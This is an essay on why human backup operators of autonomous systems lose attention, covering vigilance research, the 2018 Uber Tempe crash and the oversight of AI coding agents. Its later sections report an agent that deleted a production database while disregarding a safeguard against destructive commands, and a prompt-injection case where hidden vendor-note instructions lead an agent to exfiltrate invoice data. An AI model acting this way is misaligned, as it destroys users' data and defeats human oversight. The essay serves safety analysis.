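# Why human backup operators of autonomous systems stop paying attention, and how organizations can staff against it

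## What a backup operator does and why attention fades

A backup operator watches an autonomous system and must step in when it fails. Developers of self-driving cars put backup operators behind the wheel during road tests, and chemical plants and power networks relied on them decades earlier. The job has since spread to office software. People who use an AI agent, an AI model that takes actions such as running commands with little step-by-step instruction, often have to approve its actions or check its work. In many of these jobs, nothing else will prevent the harm if the operator doesn't. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s and found that people detect fewer problems as a quiet watch goes on, and that they tend to watch a machine less closely once it has worked well for a long time.

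Test drivers and engineers who supervise coding agents both work as backup operators today. A test driver sits in a car that steers and brakes for itself. She has nothing to do with her hands for hours, but if the software misreads something on the road, she may have only a few seconds to see it, understand it and brake. An engineer supervises a coding agent from a desk. Before the agent deletes a folder or changes a server's settings, he gets a permission prompt asking him to approve or refuse the action. He can take as long as he likes to decide, but he sees only what the prompt displays, and he may have already approved forty harmless requests since lunch.

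The driver has to watch continuously because no alarm signals a failure. An operator who answers alarms, as in many control rooms, can do other things until one sounds, provided that the alarm works. The engineer approves single actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how this works on major agent platforms, where the agent pauses before a consequential action, shows a person structured information, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or return control so that the person can change the details first. Other people review work afterwards, such as by reading finished code before it joins the main program. This removes the time pressure, but it cannot prevent anything the agent has already done. These jobs overlap in practice, since an engineer who approves every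 prompt without reading it is only reviewing afterwards, if he reviews the work at all.

### Three ways to miss the same cyclist

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Suppose the test car is heading for a cyclist whom the software has misjudged. After staring at a dark road for fifty minutes, the driver may miss the cyclist's faint reflector, which she would have noticed in the first five.

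She may also miss him because the car has handled every cyclist for three months and she now habitually looks at her phone. This is automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, typically because it rarely fails. Or she may see a shape ahead, glance at a display that shows a clear road, and leave the brake alone. Accepting a machine's output instead of checking it is called automation bias. The cyclist is in the same danger in each case, but a rest break that would have helped the tired driver would do little for the one who trusted the display.

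### The clock and the flight simulator

In the founding experiment on vigilance, in 1948, Norman Mackworth had British military personnel watch a hand that moved around a clock dial in single steps and report the occasional double step. As time went on, they caught fewer double steps and took longer to respond. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of the 75 years of research since then, report that Mackworth found a robust decline after the first half hour, with sounds as well as sights. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

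The decrement builds gradually over the first half hour, though. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, a paper on recognizing the decrement from brain recordings, it typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of it in the first 15.

What exactly declines is still in dispute, and the answer matters to anyone who employs watchers. Signal detection theory, the usual tool here, separates two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person can tell a signal from background noise. The criterion is how much evidence the person demands before reporting one. Researchers estimate sensitivity from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

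d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Say an operator starts with 80% hits and 5% false alarms, so that d′ is about 2.5. An hour later she catches only 56%. If her false alarms have dropped to 1%, d′ is still about 2.5: she sees as well as before but has become more reluctant to speak up. If her false alarms have stayed at 5%, d′ has dropped to 1.8, and she has lost some of her ability to see the problem at all.

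Reviews in the 1970s mostly found that people grew more reluctant to respond. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies then found that sensitivity itself declined in a wide variety of tasks, with an average effect size of 0.71. More recent researchers have challenged that finding, partly because people in these experiments raise so few false alarms. Klein and Feltmate also discuss the possibility that the watcher looks away or daydreams and reports nothing during those minutes. Statistically, such gaps are hard to tell apart from a mixture of lost sensitivity and growing reluctance. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, another recent review, describes the argument that motivation and effort account for much of the decline by making people more cautious about responding. That may be right, but the failure of Mackworth's exhortations is evidence against the simplest version of the argument,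 that people only need to try harder.

Rarity itself also affects how well people detect targets. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, researchers varied the percentage of displays that contained a target from 2% to 36%. When targets were more common, people caught a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms. A backup operator for a mature system may face a failure rate far below 2%.

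In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied people who, unlike Mackworth's watchers, had a machine to rely on. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a PC. They handled tracking and fuel management by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a low or a high level. For others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was.

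This result is narrower than the word "complacency" suggests, because it concerns people who had other work to do and apparently paid less attention to a machine that behaved predictably. On this evidence, a test driver who only watches should be fairly safe from complacency, at least for a half-hour session. But she is still subject to the vigilance decrement, and idle people find themselves a second task. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

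The same team ran a controlled study in which 36 participants each supervised an agent on six Python programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it was wrong and failed the automatic checks, and in two it was wrong but passed them. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality. The team had usable results for 71 of the defects that passed the checks, and participants fixed 28 of them. For 34 of the 43 they missed, participants rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

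The agent got four of every six tasks wrong, so a long run of success cannot explain these misses. Automation bias fits better, because people seem to have treated a passed check as proof. Lack of skill probably contributed too, since beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although those groups had only six and seven members. The most suggestive result is that participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This hints that the alertness prompted by a visible failure fades quickly, but the size of the drop is uncertain because those 11 cases came from only six people.

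### Why better automation can make a worse monitor

In the short and very influential paper *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who automate everything they can leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are monitoring the machine and taking over from it, and automation makes people worse at both.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent a year watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Yet he takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when he needs more skill than usual. He also lacks a current picture of the process, and if he must act at once, he has no time to form one. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand, by contrast, might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process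 was doing.

If a company installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, the operator monitoring it cannot check those decisions as they happen. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible, and she cited Mackworth for the claim that nobody can keep effective watch on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. That claim overstates the experiments, which found that detection declined but did not collapse. Her point about skill does not depend on that claim. She knew of one plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was present.

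Each improvement in the machine makes these problems worse, because the operator intervenes less often and so practices less. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies her reasoning to AI agents, arguing that "[o]versight degrades the overseer." There is still little direct evidence that agent users lose skill, though one person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed reported getting rusty at coding. On attention, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, according to which greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users reason to provide less of it.

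Better automation can reduce accidents even when it makes the operator less attentive. Suppose a system fails 10 times in 1,000 hours and its operator misses 20% of the failures, so two get through. Engineers then cut the failures to one in 1,000 hours, and the operator, who now rarely sees a failure, has a 60% chance of missing it. The average number that get through falls from two to 0.6. But a company that still assumed a 20% miss rate would expect 0.2, underestimating its risk by a factor of three.

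### The dispute over the word "complacency"

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that calling behavior complacent blames the operator for missing a signal when poor system design may be at fault. They considered the label fair only if the operator had looked at the machine less often than an optimal observer would have. The aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance quotes their objection in its article *Complacency*.

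Missing a fault does not prove that an operator was complacent. Suppose she has several instruments to watch, and the best way to divide her attention includes checking one particular gauge every ten seconds. If a fault shows on that gauge for three seconds at a random moment, it will fall between two glances 70% of the time, so she will miss most such faults even when she monitors as well as possible.

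To meet the objection, a researcher would need to record where the operator looked, calculate how often she should have checked the automation given the harm from neglecting her other tasks, and show that she checked it less often than that. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets out such a benchmark for a flight simulation with one automated task and applies it to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. So the best-known laboratory finding of complacency may partly reflect people still learning how to divide their attention.

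Critics also say that complacency is a circular explanation. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey presented a model that links complacency to biased attention and to a loss of "situation awareness", the operator's grasp of what is going on. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, responded with an older complaint by John Flach that investigators blame an operator's loss of awareness on complacency, then cite that loss as evidence that he was complacent. This is a fair criticism of many accident reports, but it is weaker when a camera or an eye tracker shows what the operator was looking at, because that evidence does not depend on the outcome.

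Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, worries that the terms used after an accident lead people to inspect either the technology or the operator, and do little to hold an organization accountable for limits of human monitoring that were already well known. But an investigation that blames "complacency" can also fault the employer. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), on a fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, the US National Transportation Safety Board called the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Its next finding faulted the company for failing to recognize and control that risk.

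### What an employer can change

Employers can't prevent every lapse of attention, but they control several of the conditions that made a difference in the experiments. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary from the University of Chichester, calls perfect vigilance "fundamentally impossible", and no company would reasonably make its product fail more often to keep the operator alert. But an employer does set the length of a watch and the timing of breaks, and decides whether operators ever learn what they missed. It also decides what other work they must do at the same time, and Parasuraman and colleagues found the effect of constant reliability when operators had other tasks. Finally, it chooses whom to hire. In the coding study, skill in Python was associated with catching more silent defects, while experience with AI agents was not.

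Automation bias looks harder to reduce. The participants who trusted the passing checks had already heard that the checks were incomplete. Seeing their own results halfway through did not make their confidence better calibrated, although they fixed more of the silent defects in the second half (18 of 35) than in the first (10 of 36).

Remedies can also backfire. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's notion of irony, a solution that enlarges the problem, to training and procedures. Bainbridge gave a small example: managers had operators keep a written log of a steady process's readings to make them pay attention, but the operators could write down the numbers without noticing what they were.

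## The Tempe crash and what investigators blamed

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday, March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90 SUV, was being driven by software that Uber's self-driving division had installed along with its own sensors. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup operator, sat alone in the driver's seat. She was finishing her second lap of an 11-mile test loop she had covered about 70 times before. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), Herzberg was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car.

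The car recorded what its sensors detected and how its software responded, and a camera inside filmed the operator, so investigators could compare the machine's failure with the person's almost moment by moment. They also had to divide responsibility for the crash between Vasquez and her employer, and critics still dispute their conclusion.

### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

Herzberg was crossing a wide, lit road where there was no crosswalk. The median had signs warning pedestrians not to cross there, but the decorative brickwork beside them looked like a path. The car was traveling at 44 mph in the right-hand lane when its radar first detected her about 350 feet ahead. The NTSB reconstructed what happened next from the car's data.

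| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Did not place her in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, alternating with unknown object | Treated her as stationary or as driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would ride along the next lane |
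| 1.5 | Unknown object | Placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Placed her fully in the car's path, recognized an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed slightly, but only because it was approaching a right turn.

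The software tracked Herzberg all the way across the road but could not predict where she was going. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the same investigation, explains that the software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It reclassified Herzberg repeatedly, and each time it treated her as a new object with no history, even though she had been crossing for several seconds. It then assumed by default that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was.

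Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, but it had trained its operators to scan the road for jaywalkers. Trainees practiced on a closed course with motorized dummies, and operators told the NTSB that they did encounter jaywalkers during tests.

When the software recognized the emergency, another rule kept it from braking immediately. Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. It didn't alert her when this pause began. Uber said it added the pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently.

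After the pause, the software would brake up to its limit if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact. The car therefore braked less hard in the worst emergencies, and a one-second delay could make a preventable collision unavoidable.

When the pause began on Mill Avenue, the car was about 22 meters from the point of impact, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. At Uber's braking limit of 7 meters per second squared, it needed about 27 meters to stop. Tempe police found that the car could brake at about 9 meters per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 meters. Because brakes take a moment to act, that margin is too thin to show that full braking would have saved Herzberg, but the car would at least have hit her far more slowly. Uber's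 settings, more than the brakes' physical limits, determined the car's speed at impact.

### The brakes that Uber had switched off

The Volvo came with a factory-installed system that warns the driver of a collision with a car or pedestrian and then brakes automatically. Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was in control. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the Volvo's brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

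After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, with different speeds and angles. The simulated system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

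The manufacturer got these results for its own product, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Thatcham Research, in the United Kingdom, provided some independent support by re-creating the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reports that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

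Engineers also solved the compatibility problem. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command would take priority. It had removed the one-second pause as well. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

Uber's design treated the operator as the main countermeasure in an emergency. With Volvo's system off on the night of the crash, nothing else would prevent harm if Vasquez failed to act.

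### Where the operator was looking

The NTSB found that Vasquez spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, nearly 11 minutes, looking down toward the bottom of the center console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same section of Mill Avenue, during her first lap. In the nearly three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The last glance began about six seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and ended about one second before impact.

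About 15 minutes before the drive, the camera had filmed Vasquez in Uber's garage taking a phone from her backpack and placing it low in the console, out of the camera's view. According to records from streaming companies, her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip.

Vasquez gave investigators a different account. She said her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the tablet through which operators reported problems with the car. But the tablet's data showed that she had last touched it 19 minutes before the crash, and that it had displayed nothing since then that required her attention.

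Her lawyers later said that she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone resting on her right knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). No camera filmed either phone's screen, so the evidence that she was watching the show is circumstantial, though fairly strong: the phone in the console, the direction of her gaze and the streaming records. Even if her lawyers were right, she was looking down for long periods in a car that she was supposed to be monitoring.

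The timing of her glances suggests complacency more than the vigilance decrement. She had been on public roads for 39 minutes when the crash happened, long enough for a decrement to develop. But her 26.5-second look came only about 15 minutes into the drive, and she had put the phone in place before leaving the garage. She apparently expected from the start that the car would not need supervision for much of the evening.

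She could still respond to a warning. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. On Mill Avenue, the alarm sounded a fifth of a second before impact.

### The probable cause and its critics

The NTSB ruled out several other explanations. Vasquez had a valid license, had completed at least three weeks of training and understood the system. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue. She had a chance to sleep for seven hours before the day of the crash, though she then traveled to Tucson, more than 100 miles away, and back before her shift. Nobody tested her for drugs or alcohol, so the finding on impairment depends on the judgment of a specially trained police officer who examined her at the scene and saw no grounds for a test. Uber's policy required a test after a crash, but no manager asked her to take one.

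The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively and failing to guard against their complacency. The board traced all three failures to a poor safety culture. For example, Uber had no safety department, and supervisors rarely watched the footage from the cameras inside its cars. The other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment.

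The board's ranking of Vasquez as the cause and Uber as only a contributor is hard to reconcile with its own findings that her distraction was typical of complacency and that Uber had not controlled that risk. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who opened the meeting on the probable cause by calling the actions of the operator and the driving system "symptoms of a deeper problem".

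The board may have reasoned that an attentive driver would have prevented the crash. It estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. But other changes would probably have prevented the crash too, such as leaving Volvo's automatic braking on. Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history after reclassifying it. Uber reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The board's reasoning would therefore apply to several causes and doesn't justify putting the operator first.

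Marc Green, who has testified as an expert witness, suspects that the ranking reflects timing. In *Death By Uber 4*, he points out that the board's report never defines "probable cause". He suggests that it follows an old usage in transportation safety, which calls the event closest to the accident the probable cause and earlier events contributing factors. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking read the finding in much this way, describing the operator's failure as the "immediate cause". A backup operator will nearly always be blamed under such a rule, because her job is to act last. So will an engineer who approves a destructive command from an AI agent, since his click comes just before the damage.

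Green also argues that the board was inconsistent. Herzberg stepped into the car's path and the software held back the brakes during the same few seconds, yet the board listed her action as a contributing factor and left the software's out of its statement on the probable cause. His complaint about the software is only partly fair, because in its detailed findings the board criticized Uber for failing to manage the limits of its software and said that the rule on emergency braking increased the risk of testing.

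Green would instead ask who had the most time, knowledge and resources to prevent the crash. He assigns most of the responsibility to Uber, which had months to design safer tests, and to Herzberg, who could have waited for a gap in traffic. His approach is useful for a company examining its own part, but less useful as a criticism of Herzberg, because Uber already knew that pedestrians sometimes crossed in front of its cars and could not count on them to stop.

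He is less convincing when he calls Vasquez's behavior inevitable. Nobody could watch the same road with full attention for 73 laps, as he says, and some lapses were bound to happen, but she did not have to keep a phone within view for the whole drive. She knew that Uber prohibited phone use, and Wired describes a poster in the garage warning operators about it. The NTSB called her 26.5-second look a clear example of deliberate distraction.

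Green also says that Vasquez could reasonably expect a timely request to take over. That describes Level 3 automation, in which a car drives itself but may prompt a person to take control. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, likewise describes the car as Level 3 and asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. But Uber's procedures required operators to monitor the road continuously, with their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, rather than wait for a prompt. It is fair to ask Uber whether people can keep that up for hours, but Vasquez knew that it was her job.

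Vasquez's behavior could be both deliberate and typical. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe, and a company of that size can expect some of them to pick up their phones during long, uneventful drives, even though each operator is making a choice and the company may not be able to tell which ones will do it. The board's ranking obscures this by putting one person's choice and a company's predictable risk on a single scale. If Uber had replaced Vasquez with someone more careful a month before the crash, it would have lowered the risk on her shifts, but every car in the fleet would still have had the same software and its automatic emergency braking disabled.

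Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg came closest to judging the operator and the company by the same standard. In a concurring statement, he attributed Vasquez's phone use to automation complacency and applied the same term to Uber's managers, who had removed the second person from each car when testing was going well.

The NTSB could argue that it does not assign blame. Its regulations define its investigations as fact-finding, with no opposing parties and no purpose of determining liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Its six recommendations are consistent with this position, since all went to organizations: two to the federal highway safety agency, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials and one to Uber. Through them, the board tried to correct the contributing factors.

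Few readers will know these rules. Green predicted that most people would take the probable cause as a verdict on Vasquez, and at least some coverage supports his prediction. In its story on the end of her criminal case, NHPR wrote that the board had found her failure to watch the road to be "the main cause of the crash".

### Why only the operator faced charges

Vasquez did not expect to be prosecuted at first. Wired reports that an officer told her on the night of the crash that the case could hypothetically become criminal, but added, "I don't foresee it going that way." Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon afterward.

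Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, referred the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, because it had once taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. In a letter of March 4, 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her office did not explain its reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Fortune (2019) reported that Polk also called in the letter for the police to investigate Vasquez further.

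WAMC's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* (2019) noted that, despite the decision not to charge Uber, prosecutors could still have pursued individual managers or employees, and the company could still have faced civil suits. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told the reporter that the letter was "not necessarily exculpatory" and doubted that it revealed much about how the law would treat developers in later cases.

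On September 15, 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street-safety advocates objected to charging her alone. They wanted her employer, the carmaker and the road's designers held responsible too.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator, even one who had little control over the machine, can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, protecting the technology and the organization behind it.

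The Tempe crash fits her description only in part. Vasquez was the only one to face criminal charges, although Uber's software and its disabling of the car's automatic braking also contributed to the crash. But she had more control than the term suggests, since she could have braked at any time. The crash also hurt Uber, which paid a settlement, lost permission to test in Arizona and closed its Tempe operation two months later.

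Elish's idea may fit some private cars better, because their drivers are customers with no employer to train or supervise them. Krikorian's *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (2026) describes how Tesla's driver-assistance system can work well enough to make its users complacent, while the data Tesla collects often leave them, rather than the company, legally responsible.

On July 28, 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge than negligent homicide. According to NHPR, her lawyer argued at the hearing that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. He said a crash "was not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. The defense asked for six months of unsupervised probation, but Judge David Garbarino imposed three years of supervised probation. The felony could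 become a misdemeanor if she completed it.

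## Deciding what a person can be relied on to catch

Before a company decides how many backup operators to hire or how long their shifts should last, it has to decide which failures to leave to them. Uber left emergency braking to its operators, assuming that an attentive one would recognize a hazard and take over in time. A company can check an assumption like that before anyone gets hurt. A person can serve as the last safeguard against a harm if she has time to act, can see the danger, and encounters it often enough to keep looking for it. When a job doesn't meet one of these conditions, hiring someone more careful will help only a little, and the company has to redesign the job or give it to something other than a person.

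### The time budget on Mill Avenue

Time is the easiest of these to check. Take the interval between the moment a person could first notice the danger and the moment of harm, then subtract however long the remedy takes to work:

time left for the person = time until the harm − time the remedy takes

She has to notice the danger, understand it and act within what remains.

The NTSB made this calculation for an attentive driver in Vasquez's seat. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car was then near the end of a curve, where drivers don't usually scan beyond their own lane. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was about 243 feet away. Stopping from 44 mph would have taken 2.1 seconds. The driver would therefore have had to brake within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve (the rounded figures give 1.8), or within 3.5 seconds of the radar's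 detection if she had spotted Herzberg that early. The board's estimate of two to four seconds comes from these two figures.

The subtraction slightly understates the time the driver had to react, because it assumes the car keeps its full speed while braking. A car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. A calculation from distances gives the driver about 2.6 seconds from the end of the curve, or 4.2 seconds from the radar's detection. That is enough for someone already watching the road, but a single look at a phone can take that long.

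Herzberg was visible. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, and the NTSB found that nothing blocked the view during the last 5.6 seconds. But an operator could not see whether the car would respond to the person ahead. Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misread an object. An operator who followed that rule had to wait to see whether the car would slow down, which used up part of the two to four seconds she had.

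Uber's rule for emergencies left her even less time. The software held back the brakes partly so that the operator could take over, but when that pause began, the car was only about a meter from the last point at which braking could stop it in time, so she would have had to brake in less than a tenth of a second. An operator could prevent this crash only by acting before the software had recognized any danger. That is much harder than taking over on request, because she would have had to judge every hazard as if she were driving, for hours, without touching the controls.

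Operators also had little reason to expect such an emergency. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Across all its test sites, the company recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. A test car struck something only twice: a bent post in a bicycle lane, and a parked car after the operator had swerved to avoid oncoming traffic. An attentive person could have done the job on Mill Avenue, but with emergencies so rare, the operator had little reason to stay attentive.

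### Why Google gave up on the attentive driver

Google ran into this problem years before the crash and decided not to rely on drivers at all. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), an account by the company that grew out of Google's car project, describes a trial in the fall of 2012. Google lent its self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the team for the freeway part of their commutes. It told the employees that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. The employees signed forms promising to do so and knew a camera was filming them.

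Volunteers testing Google's autopilot feature loved the cars and stopped watching the road. One turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Others napped, put on makeup and fiddled with their phones, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). Gulf Times reported that John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, called the findings "pretty scary" and said that people found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness".

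Google considered features that would keep drivers engaged. It cited a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and a federal study in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to alerts, long enough for a car at 65 mph to travel about three-tenths of a mile. These figures are for people returning to driving from something else, whereas the NTSB's two to four seconds are for a driver who is already watching. The commuters had begun doing other things while the car drove, so the longer figures applied to them. Google stopped developing features that required a driver to take control in dangerous situations and aimed for cars that needed no human intervention.

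Waymo gave this account while competing with carmakers that relied on drivers, and it did not say how many volunteers looked away or how often. Even so, the trial is a useful warning to employers, because some volunteers looked away despite a promise, a signature and a visible camera. Google was deciding what to sell, but a company that tests unfinished software on public roads will usually still want someone in the car, so it has to avoid making that person the only safeguard.

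### Nine seconds to delete a database

An AI agent can leave a person even less time than a car does. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with its login credentials during a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. It tried to fix the problem by deleting the company's production database, disregarding a safeguard against destructive commands without the user's approval. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that PocketOS's founder received no request for confirmation. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and rental businesses temporarily lost their bookings.

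The agent had found an access token on the user's computer and sent the deletion directly to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, explains that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used carried out deletions immediately. The backups also appeared to be gone, but Railway had separate copies and recovered the data. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the interface.

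Even if someone had been watching the agent's screen the whole time, nine seconds would have been too short for most people to read an unfamiliar command, work out what it would destroy and stop it. In an experiment on approval prompts described below, people took a median of 16 seconds to decide, even when the prompt contained only a short description. The table compares the time available to stop this deletion, under different designs, with the time available on Mill Avenue.

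| Case | Time until the harm | Time the remedy takes | Time left for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Avenue, from the end of the curve | 3.9 seconds | 2.1 seconds | About 2 seconds |
| Mill Avenue, from the software's recognition of the emergency | 1.2 seconds | 2.1 seconds | Practically none |
| Database deletion with no prompt | 9 seconds at most | A moment to stop the agent | Too little to understand the command |
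| The same deletion behind a permission prompt | None passes until she approves | A click to refuse | As long as she likes |
| The same deletion with a 48-hour delay | 48 hours | A moment to undo it | Almost 48 hours |

Software designers, unlike carmakers, can therefore give people more time to catch a mistake. The best change is probably to make deletions reversible, because that helps even when nobody was watching. PocketOS would have noticed a missing database within hours, whatever its staff had approved. But if an agent publishes a password or sends customer records to a stranger, nobody can take them back, so a check has to come before the action. Speed also matters when damage accumulates. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted an average of more than 460 files a second. At that rate, a user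 who took ten seconds to react would have lost over 4,000.

### What the person approving can see

A person reading a permission prompt can take as long as she needs, but the prompt may not show her the danger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. Someone could read every word of the prompt and still approve it, because what makes the action wrong happened several steps earlier.

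One study tested how much showing people more information helps them judge an agent's requests. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw only one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
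| The exact details of the action too | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

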